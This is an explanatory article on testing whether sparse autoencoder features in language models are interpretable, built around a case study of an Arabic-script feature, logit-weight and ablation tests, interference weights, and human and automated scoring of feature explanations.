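# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features are interpretable: activating examples, encoder and decoder directions, effects on logits, and counterparts in other dictionaries

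## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what can be checked about it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It describes each internal state of the model as a sum of a few building blocks, called features, drawn from a set of thousands, called the dictionary. Researchers hope to explain what a model computes in terms of these features. For example, one feature might be active on Arabic script and another on words related to cold. Training does not label the features, so researchers must then work out whether each one stands for anything a person would recognise and whether the model uses it.

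### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the standard design, computes these scores. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix to get a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates that vector. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token, to get the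 scores, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one.

Each block adds its output to the same vector, so the logits are a sum of one contribution from each block, except that layer normalisation rescales the vector by a factthat depends on all of its entries. Ferrando and colleagues note that this step can be treated as linear if the scaling factor is held constant. Most of what follows about how features affect the output relies on that approximation.

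### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the individual values inside a feedforward block, are the obvious units to study, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

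The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each one a direction spread over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this comes about in very small networks. They trained a network to store five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each property absent 80% of the time), it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, because directions that are not at right angles overlap, and one active property looks like faint activity in others. When properties rarely occur together, interference does little harm. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at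 exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training can favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. They gave up on building models with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed an ordinary model after training.

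### The autoencoder and its loss

Take one internal vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries. It may come from the residual stream or, as in Bricken and colleagues' study, from the neurons of a feedforward block. Their autoencoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d .$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_e$ is the encoder direction of one feature, and each column of $W_d$ is the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of one feature. The entry $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, which is never negative because ReLU turns negative values into zero. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. The reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, so each active feature adds its decoder direction, scaled by its activation. There are more features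 than entries in $\mathbf{x}$. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 features for 512 neurons.

Training adjusts all of these numbers, while the language model itself stays frozen, to make the following loss as small as possible on average over the training vectors (about 8 billion of them in that study):

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k-\hat{x}_k)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i} f_i .$$

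The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the $\lambda$ term penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features and makes them easier to interpret, but loses more information in the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

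Later dictionaries enforce sparsity differently but are otherwise the same. TopK autoencoders keep the K largest activations and set the others to zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, and penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. Its dictionaries for the smallest Qwen3 model studied have about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time.

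Look at what the loss leaves out. It has no term for whether a person can make sense of a feature. It also has no term for what the language model predicts next. Bricken and colleagues draw the practical consequence: because training never used the downstream effects of a feature, those effects can serve as validation. They need some, since an autoencoder could in principle learn patterns in the text that pass through the model's activations without the model relying on them. (End-to-end autoencoders, a variant in Shu and colleagues' taxonomy, do train on the model's output, so for them this check is less independent.)

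Reconstruction measures score a whole dictionary, so they provide little information about any one feature in it. Different measures can also diverge. He and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the activations their dictionaries captured, and how well the language model performed when it ran on the reconstructions. Allowing more active features barely changed the captured variance but generally improved the model's performance.

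### One direction detects, the other writes

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder direction reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature is active. The decoder direction is what the feature writes back when it is active. Neel Nanda explains why the two need not match in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. The encoder direction may tilt away from similar features to avoid responding to them, whereas the decoder direction only has to represent the feature's own direction as well as it can. Bricken and colleagues saw this with three features for different kinds of base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), whose decoder directions were close together while their encoder directions tilted further apart.

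In trained dictionaries, a feature's encoder and decoder directions differ measurably. A list of texts that activate a feature is therefore evidence about what its encoder detects, but it does not establish how the feature affects the model's output.

### Effects on the output

The simplest way to read an output effect is the logit lens. One takes an internal state from the middle of the model and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to it, as though no layers remained. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the same projection works for the output of a single component, where its name is direct logit attribution. Applied to a decoder direction, it gives the feature's logit weights, one number per vocabulary token:

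$$\mathbf{w}_i = \mathbf{d}_i W_U ,$$

leaving normalisation aside. (If the autoencoder works on neurons, $\mathbf{d}_i$ must first pass through the feedforward block's output matrix.) At activation $f_i$ the feature adds $f_i w_{i,t}$ to the logit of token $t$.

That is a direct effect, a term that *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes from causal inference. The direct effect of a change is the difference it makes to a logit when every other component is held at its original value, so that the change reaches the logit directly, not through later layers. The total effect is the difference the same change makes when all later layers recompute.

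McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers in a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect, even though later layers also lost an input. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often replaced part of its contribution, and late feedforward blocks that had been lowering the favoured token's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. A single feature is much smaller than a layer, so the 70% figure can't be assumed to apply to features. Still, logit weights alone are an unreliable guide to what happens in a deep model.

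Ablation measures a feature's total effect. The experimenter sets the feature's activation to zero by replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x}-f_i\mathbf{d}_i$, then runs the rest of the model. Subtracting from the original vector rather than the reconstruction keeps the autoencoder's errors out of the comparison. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares setting a value to zero with setting it to its dataset average, and treats the two as different doses of one intervention. Zero is a natural dose for a sparse feature because the feature is off on most tokens.

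In steering, the experimenter adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, or raises the feature's activation, and observes what the model writes. Bricken and colleagues steered by holding a feature at the highest activation they had observed.

### A worked example

Suppose a toy model has states with three entries, a vocabulary of four words, no normalisation, and no layers after the point where we look. The state is $(2, 1, 0)$. A feature has encoder direction $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and bias $-0.5$, and the decoder offset is zero. Its activation is

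$$2\times1 + 1\times0.5 + 0\times0 - 0.5 = 2 .$$

The feature's decoder direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. Its dot product with each word's unembedding vector is the feature's logit weight for that word. Multiplying that weight by the feature's activation, 2, gives its contribution to the word's logit here. The last four columns compare the full state, $(2,1,0)$, with the state after ablation, $(2,1,0)-2\times(0.6,0.8,0)=(0.8,-0.6,0)$.

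| Word | Unembedding vector | Logit weight | Contribution | Logit, feature on | Logit, ablated | Probability, on | Probability, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | (1, 1, 0) | 1.4 | +2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 35% |
| ice | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1.1 | +2.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 26% | 23% |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5% | 29% |
| hot | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.6 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.5% | 13% |

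The feature looks like a "cold" feature, and at activation 2 it adds 2.8 to the logit of "cold". Softmax exponentiates logits, so this multiplies the odds of "cold" against "the" by $e^{2.8}$, about 16. At activation 1 the factor would be $e^{1.4}$, about 4, because doubling the activation squares the factor. Pinning the feature at 5 would give a factor of about 1,100.

So logits grow linearly with activation, while odds grow exponentially. At activation 0.2, the same feature shifts those odds by only about a third, which is one reason to care most about a feature's strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues also argue that strong activations matter most. They consider the argument strong for their one-layer model and heuristic for deeper models, where later layers come between the feature and the logits.

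A large change in a token's logit or odds may barely change its probability. Ablation cuts the logit of "ice" by 2.2, but the probability of "ice" hardly changes because the logit of "cold" falls even further. If the odds of "cold" had started at one to a million, multiplying them by 16 would still have left its probability negligible. Bricken and colleagues list this as one way logit weights can overstate a feature's importance. The feature may also never be active enough to matter, or the linear treatment of normalisation may be a poor approximation.

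In this toy model, the direct and total effects of ablation are both $-2.8$ for "cold". If a later layer compensated for the ablation by adding 1.5 back, the direct effect would still be $-2.8$, but the total effect would be $-1.3$.

The example also shows that the encoder, not the decoder, determines whether the feature is active. The state $(0, 1, 0)$ overlaps strongly with the decoder direction, but the encoder gives it $0.5-0.5=0$, so the feature stays off.

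### What the experiments ask

Nothing in the arithmetic made this a feature for cold. Only the names of the words did, and a real dictionary has thousands of features and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The experiments come down to a handful of questions:

- What activates the feature? This takes in specificity (when the feature is active, how often is the supposed context there?) and sensitivity (when the context is there, how often is the feature active?).
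- Which tokens does it promote or suppress, by its logit weights and when someone ablates it or steers with it?
- Do the two answers agree? A feature active on Arabic script that raises the logits of Arabic characters makes a better case than either finding alone.
- Does a similar feature turn up in another dictionary, or in another model trained from a different random start?
- Would a random control pass as well? Text has plenty of structure of its own, and people are good at finding themes in a list of twenty examples.

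## An Arabic-script feature tested from input to output in a one-layer model

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the full set of tests to a single feature, which responds to Arabic script. They examined the text that activates it and the tokens it makes more likely, then looked for its counterpart in a second model. Its label, A/1/3450, means model A, dictionary 1, feature 3450.

Model A is a small transformer with one attention block followed by one feedforward block of 512 neurons. Its residual stream has 128 entries. The researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text corpus. Dictionary A/1 is the 4,096-feature dictionary introduced earlier. The researchers also trained a model B on the same corpus with the same settings but a different random seed, and made a matching dictionary, B/1.

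They tried to establish five claims about the feature:

1. When the feature is active, Arabic script is usually present (specificity).
2. When Arabic script is present, the feature is usually active (sensitivity).
3. The feature has a fitting effect on the model's output.
4. The feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. The same method finds a similar feature in a different model.

"Towards Monosemanticity" tests most carefully whether the feature is active only on Arabic script, because a feature active only in one rare, specific context can't be polysemantic in the usual way.

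### A formula for "Arabic script"

Checking the first two claims over millions of tokens requires a program that recognises Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues call such a program a proxy. For a string of text $s$ it computes

$$\text{score}(s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)},$$

which is positive when the string is more probable in Arabic text than in the corpus at large. They chose a log ratio because features add to logits, which are themselves on a log scale, so they expected activations to track log-likelihoods.

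Estimating the probability of a string in Arabic directly would take a model of Arabic. Bayes' rule avoids this. It gives $P(s\mid\text{Arabic})=P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)\,P(s)/P(\text{Arabic})$, so $P(s)$ cancels and the score becomes

$$\text{score}(s)=\log P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)-\log P(\text{Arabic}).$$

The first term is easy to estimate because Arabic script has its own blocks of character codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The researchers set $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character in $s$ comes from those blocks, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. Arabic makes up about 0.13% of the training tokens. With that figure for $P(\text{Arabic})$ and natural logarithms, an all-Arabic string scores about $+6.6$ and any other string about $-16.4$, so the proxy's value is nearly always clearly high or clearly low.

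The tokeniser often splits one Arabic character into two tokens. When scoring one of these tokens on its own, the researchers sampled places where it occurs and used the fraction that were in Arabic script. The feature's activation at a token can also depend on the preceding text, so they scored different stretches of text ending at that token and kept the highest score.

The proxy has a known flaw, which is that it counts spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

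### When the feature is active

Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active. The share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when the activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but it means that three-quarters of the weakest activations fall on tokens that the proxy does not count as Arabic.

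Some of those may be mistakes by the proxy, but others may be real. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature might sit at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would make its behaviour inconsistent at low activations, and they concede that some of the weak activations may reflect polysemanticity. They argue that weak activations matter less, and when they weighted each token by how active the feature was, most of the total came from Arabic text. This is a fair argument in a one-layer model, but it doesn't explain the weak activations.

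The feature's sensitivity is less impressive, because it misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was off at five occurrences of the prefix "ال" ("al-", the equivalent of "the"), and a different Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was active at exactly those places. Other gaps occur where the tokeniser splits a character. For example, it turns the letter "ث" into two byte tokens, `\xd8` and `\xab`. A/1/3450 typically responds only to the last token of such a pair, while A/1/3399 responds to the first. The dictionary therefore covers Arabic script with several features, of which A/1/3450 is the most active.

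Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a Pearson correlation of 0.74 with the proxy (thresholded at zero). The correlation drops when the feature misses Arabic tokens or is active elsewhere, but also when it is stronger on some Arabic tokens than on others, so 0.74 is not the fraction of Arabic tokens it catches. For a rare context, even a detector active on every Arabic token and nowhere else would have a correlation of roughly $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ with a yes-or-no proxy, where $c$ is the standard deviation of its activations on Arabic tokens divided by their mean. If $c$ is 1, that correlation is 0.71. So 0.74 is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the feature misses tokens or just varies in strength, and the individual gaps above are more informative.

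### What the feature does to the next token

Because this autoencoder works on neurons, the formula for logit weights has extra steps before the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\mathbf{w}_i=\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\;\pi\,L\;W_U .$$

The decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a list of 512 neuron values. The output weights of the feedforward block, $W_{\text{down}}$, convert it into 128 numbers for the residual stream. The next two matrices approximate layer normalisation. The matrix $\pi$ subtracts the mean, and $L$ rescales each entry by a fixed amount, although the true scaling factor changes with the input. The paper cites *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for this approximation.

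Bricken and colleagues then shift the weights so that their median is zero. The shift does not change the probabilities, because it adds the same constant to every logit. A positive weight now means that the feature raises a token's logit relative to the typical token's.

This test is unusually clean because the model has only one layer. After the feature writes to the residual stream, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. No later layer can alter the feature's contribution or compensate for its removal, as McGrath and colleagues saw later layers do in a deeper model. The direct and total effects are therefore the same, apart from the normalisation. The researchers note that a model whose features affect the output so linearly may favour linear features, which could make the results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

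In a plot of the logit weights of A/1/3450, most tokens sat in a large hump around zero. A second, much smaller hump far to the right consisted of Arabic characters and tokens that form parts of them, such as `\xd8` and `\xd9`, which are often the first half of a split Arabic character.

This still doesn't prove that the model uses the feature to predict Arabic. The activations may be too weak, the tokens too unlikely to begin with, or the treatment of normalisation too rough.

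Ablation on real text deals with all of these together. The researchers ablated the feature at every token of a passage. This removes exactly what the feature normally contributes, with the other features present and the real normalisation applied. In a short passage where A/1/3450 was active on every token, ablating it made every Arabic token less likely and a full stop more likely. Passages with about half the activation showed smaller effects in the same direction. Across the displayed passages, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. Its sister features stayed on throughout, so the result measures what this one feature adds to the rest of the Arabic group.

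The last output test is pinning. The researchers gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation even for a model this weak, and held A/1/3450 at its observed maximum while sampling what came next. The generated text fitted the Arabic-script interpretation. Pinning vividly shows what the feature can do, but it forces the feature to an extreme where it would normally be off, so ablation is better evidence of what the feature ordinarily does.

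### Comparing the feature with neurons

A dictionary would be less interesting if its features merely matched neurons that were already easy to interpret. To check for this, the researchers first searched each neuron's 20 top activating examples for Arabic script. They found it in one neuron's examples. Of those 20 examples, 18 were in English, one was in Arabic script and one was in Cyrillic.

The feature's decoder direction has 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest are all negative. For comparison, a direction of length 1 spread evenly over 512 neurons would have coefficients of about 0.04. So the feature draws on many neurons.

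Those contributions could still cancel so that one neuron accounts for most of the feature's activation. The researchers therefore also looked for the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's. This is neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part. Many of its top logit weights are for Russian and Korean tokens. The researchers note that this mixture fits superposition, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic feature.

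### A counterpart in a second model

To find a counterpart to A/1/3450, the researchers correlated its activations with those of every feature in B/1 over about 41 million tokens. The best match was B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91. It also responds to Arabic script, and is somewhat more specific than A/1/3450 at activations between 0 and 1. Ablating either feature has similar effects.

The search used only activations, which leaves the logit weights as a separate check. Their correlation is just 0.23.

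The two features are active on nearly the same tokens, yet they seem to do different things. A scatter plot with one axis for each model explains most of this apparent contradiction. The Arabic tokens cluster in the top right corner, so both features raise them strongly. The other tokens form a large cloud in the middle with little correlation. A correlation across the vocabulary weights every token equally, so it mostly reflects this cloud, which contains most of the tokens.

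A made-up example shows how far this can lower the correlation. Suppose 1% of the vocabulary is Arabic tokens, and both features give each of them a weight of 5.5 and every other token a weight of 0. Every weight also has random noise added, with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for each model. The correlation between the two features' logit weights is then about 0.23, even though both features raise the same Arabic tokens.

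A more extreme pair in the same dictionaries is A/1/3949 and B/1/3321. Both are active mainly on "pone", which stands for the journal PLOS One in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and both predict the full stop that follows. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively. The full stop is the only token with a large weight in both models, and the other tokens add only noise to the comparison.

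Bricken and colleagues therefore multiplied the feature's activation at each position by its logit weight for the next token in the text, and compared features on these products. Tokens that never come next when the feature is active do not affect the comparison. By this measure, features that were active together across the two models were generally also useful for predicting the same tokens.

### Interference weights

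The researchers suspected that the cloud consists of "interference". Ideally, an Arabic feature would have a weight of zero for every unrelated token. But all the features' effects pass through a residual stream with 128 entries, so the table of logit weights, which has 4,096 rows and one column per vocabulary token, has rank at most 128. The model therefore can't set the weights independently, and getting the important ones right leaves unwanted weights elsewhere.

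Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) tested this 2023 hypothesis in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using a network small enough for the right answer to be known. The network compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers, $\mathbf{h}=W\mathbf{x}$, and then approximates the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$. The effective weights between inputs and outputs are $W^{\top}W$. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but $W^{\top}W$ has rank 20, which is too low for 100 features, so stray connections appear between them.

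The researchers removed each weight and recorded whether the loss rose, to tell real weights from stray ones. The histogram of weights resembled the one for features in the 2023 model, with a large hump near zero and a small group of real weights to the right. When they trained a second copy from a different random seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the stray weights were unrelated between the two. This reproduces the scatter plot for the Arabic feature and makes the 2023 explanation plausible, but doesn't prove it. The researchers stopped training early because that matched the original plots better, and they describe the note as very preliminary.

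*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives direct evidence from a trained language model. This model also has one layer, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. One example concerns the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". On the direct path from the current token to the logits, the largest weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The example involves no autoencoder, so a badly learned feature can't be the cause.

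They measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})\big],$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, $p$ is the model's output distribution, and the average runs over the corpus. For a weight that adds $a$ to the logit of a single token with probability $p_t$, the variance is $a^2p_t(1-p_t)$. Suppose $a=1$. If the token had a 20% chance, the contribution at that position is 0.08 nats (the unit of the loss). If it had a one-in-a-million chance, the contribution is 0.0000005. This is why a feature can have large logit weights on implausible tokens at almost no cost to the model.

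The results complicate the simple division between real weights on the right and noise in the middle. Turner and colleagues describe a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights are helpful and easy to understand. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest raw weights are for Arabic-script tokens, and those weights are either ineffective or harmful. Judged by its top logit weights alone, the French feature would seem to predict Arabic. For A/1/3450, the ablations on real Arabic text rule out this kind of mistake.

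Interference is also common. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the weights in their expanded version of the model, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats.

### When the proxy is at fault

Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis for features that respond to DNA sequences, base64 strings and Hebrew. For DNA, the proxy treats text as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. For base64, it gives each of the 64 allowed characters a probability of 1/64. The Hebrew proxy works like the Arabic one.

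| Context | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Counterpart in B/1 | Correlation with counterpart | Most correlated neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 | 489: various non-English languages |
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 | 67: DNA only a tiny part |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 | 470: also code, HTML and web addresses |
| Hebrew | A/1/416 | 0.55 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 | 489: various non-English languages |

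The correlation with the proxy varies a good deal, but the correlation with the counterpart hardly does. If the low proxy scores came from features that were active more or less at random, one would not expect a second model to reproduce them so closely. (Two models could still share the same systematic error, so this doesn't show that the features match their labels.)

For DNA, the researchers looked at random examples where the proxy and the feature disagreed. In all but two, the feature indicated a DNA sequence that the proxy was too strict to match. For example, the space in "TGG AGT" makes the proxy fail. The feature was also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", which introduces the DNA, and ablating the feature there made the model worse at predicting what followed. In the opposite kind of disagreement, the proxy matched a sequence one token before the feature became active.

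With base64, the proxy is too broad. Hexadecimal strings use only digits and the letters A to F, all of which are legal in base64, so they trigger the proxy too. The dictionary has a separate feature for them, A/1/3817. It also divides base64 among three features. A/1/2357 mostly responds to letters and A/1/2364 to single digits. The tokeniser explains this split. It would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit implies that the next token will not be a digit, and A/1/2364 has much lower logit weights for digits than A/1/2357 does. The third feature, A/1/1544, seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded its top activating examples and found ordinary ASCII text. A low correlation with "base64" therefore partly reflected a label that was too crude for what the dictionary had learned.

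The logit weights for base64 are also harder to separate from interference than those for Arabic, because the relevant tokens don't form a distinct peak. A token such as "fr" can occur in a base64 string, but it is also a common abbreviation for French, so the feature raises its logit only slightly. Olah and colleagues use this feature to show why one can't remove the interference just by discarding small logit weights.

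For Hebrew, the proxy is partly at fault because it counts spaces and punctuation in Hebrew text against the feature, although the feature is right to be active there. The feature is also incomplete. A second feature, A/1/1016, responds to `\xd7`, the byte that begins most split Hebrew characters, and predicts the byte that completes them.

### Reading the feature from the output side

So far A/1/3450 has looked like a detector for Arabic that incidentally raises the logits of Arabic tokens, but its effect on the logits may be what defines it. The feature sits in the model's last block, where a pattern of neuron activations amounts to a change in the logits, apart from the effect of normalisation. An autoencoder trained on those patterns may simply find changes that the model often makes to its predictions. The passages that activate a feature would then be the places in the Pile where that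 change is useful, and a different corpus might have suggested a different label.

Bricken and colleagues accept part of this. They say that all the features they found in this model can be read as actions as well as responses to input, and that the action reading sometimes explains more. For example, A/0/341, a feature from a smaller dictionary, is most active on "the" in mathematical writing and is also active on words like "special" and "this". These words are puzzling as a category of inputs, but they all come before noun phrases, and the feature raises the logits of words such as "denominator". The same explanation applies to the DNA feature's response to "5'-", which is not itself DNA but comes just before it.

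For Arabic, the two readings are very hard to separate because the token after an Arabic token is usually Arabic. This also makes the agreement between input and output weaker evidence. Training rewards a model for raising the probability of whatever tends to come next, so if a feature is active on Arabic text and has any useful effect, that effect is probably to make Arabic tokens more likely. The output tests do establish that the model uses the feature, which the activating examples alone could not. They are weaker evidence that "Arabic script" is the right description of it, rather than "places where Arabic is likely to come next".

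The choice of features is also a limitation. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked these four because they were easy to analyse. Each has a context that a program can define by its characters. Most features lack such a context, and the researchers give text about fantasy games as an example for which a simple proxy would be hard to write. Four successes with features chosen this way are weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary, for which the paper relies on human ratings and automated scores.

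## Blind ratings and automated scores of feature explanations

Bricken and colleagues used a random sample to find out how interpretable the typical feature is. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. They excluded 168 features that were never active in 100 million examples and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million, so the results apply to the remaining 89% of the dictionary.

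### The rubric and its results

Jermyn began by forming an interpretation of each unit from the text that activates it and the tokens with its largest positive logit weights. He then gave points as follows:

| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| His confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the positive logit effects fit it | 0–3 |
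| If some logit effects do not fit, whether a gap in size separates them from those that do | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The ranges add up to 15, but the stated maximum is 14, because the one-point item does not apply when the logit effects fit perfectly.

He rated 412 activation intervals (bands of a unit's activation range) from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues say that, very subjectively, they found features quite interpretable above a score of 8.

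Output effects contribute at most 3 points, so a feature could score 8, or as high as 11, on its activating text alone. A score of 12 requires some fit with the logit weights. The logit points are not an independent check, because Jermyn had already used the logit weights to form the interpretation.

He was also the only rater, and he had helped write the rubric. The blinding may have been imperfect too, since he could guess that a unit responding to several unrelated things was probably a neuron. These problems make the exact gap of 12 points less reliable, but they could hardly account for a gap that large on a 14-point scale.

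### Why the strongest examples mislead

Jermyn rated intervals because a unit's strongest examples can make it look simpler than it is. A hypothetical neuron might be active on 1,000 tokens in a corpus, with an activation of about 9 on 100 tokens in legal citations and about 3 on 900 tokens in recipes. Its top 20 examples would all be citations, so a reader would call it a citation neuron, although 90% of the tokens that activate it are in recipes. Bricken and colleagues say that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in this way, and that their earlier work relied too much on top examples.

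They therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 evenly spaced intervals and sampled uniformly from them. Jermyn judged how well each interval fitted his interpretation of the whole unit, and higher intervals fitted better than lower ones, as they had for the Arabic feature. This sampling still makes a feature that is usually only weakly active look more interpretable than a random draw from the text would, because all of its weakest activations fall into one of the 11 intervals.

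### Scoring by simulation

A whole dictionary has too many features to rate by hand. Earlier in 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had published an automated method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, along with the activations, and had it write a short explanation of the neuron. In a second call, GPT-4 received only the explanation and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

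*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a typical recipe for applying this to features:

1. Measure the feature's activation on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, and rescale it to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes the explanation.
3. Have a second model, GPT-3.5, predict the activations on five other strong fragments and five random ones, using only the explanation.
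4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

The explanation and half of the test are based on the top of the activation range, so "legal citations" could score well for the made-up neuron above.

Bricken and colleagues sampled more widely, giving Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, 49 examples from across the activation range. These included random text and passages in which the feature's strongest tokens appear in other contexts. Claude then predicted activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each, making 540 predictions in all. In 20 of the new examples, the feature's strongest tokens again appeared out of context. These examples reveal explanations that are too broad, such as "the word 'the'" for a feature that activates on "the" only in writing about machine learning. Features scored clearly higher than neurons, in agreement with the human ratings.

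A test set like this contains far more active tokens than ordinary text does. Bricken and colleagues tried correcting for that by weighting each token by how common its kind is in the corpus, and many features' scores fell close to zero. Features are typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight went to tokens where the feature was off, and even a low rate of false positives outweighed the correct predictions. The researchers call this weighting the principled correction, but point out that it favours explanations of what a feature does *not* respond to. They used the unweighted scores for their main comparison.

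### Detection and fuzzing

When a feature is nearly always off, predicting its activations is mostly a matter of predicting whether it is active at all. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) therefore treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a scorer model reads the explanation and a passage, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the scorer reads a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active. For a feature that responds to words about going back, a mark on "retreat" in "they were forced to retreat" would be correct, and a mark on "they" would be wrong.

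Here is a made-up detection result for one explanation, on 100 passages where the feature is active and 100 where it is not:

| | Scorer says active | Scorer says not active |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 80 | 20 |
| Feature not active | 10 | 90 |

The accuracy is 170 out of 200, or 85%. Recall, the share of activating passages that the scorer finds, is 80%. Precision, the share of its "active" verdicts that are right, is 80 out of 90, or 89%. (Recall here corresponds to what earlier sections called the feature's specificity, and precision to its sensitivity, because the classifier is now the explanation.)

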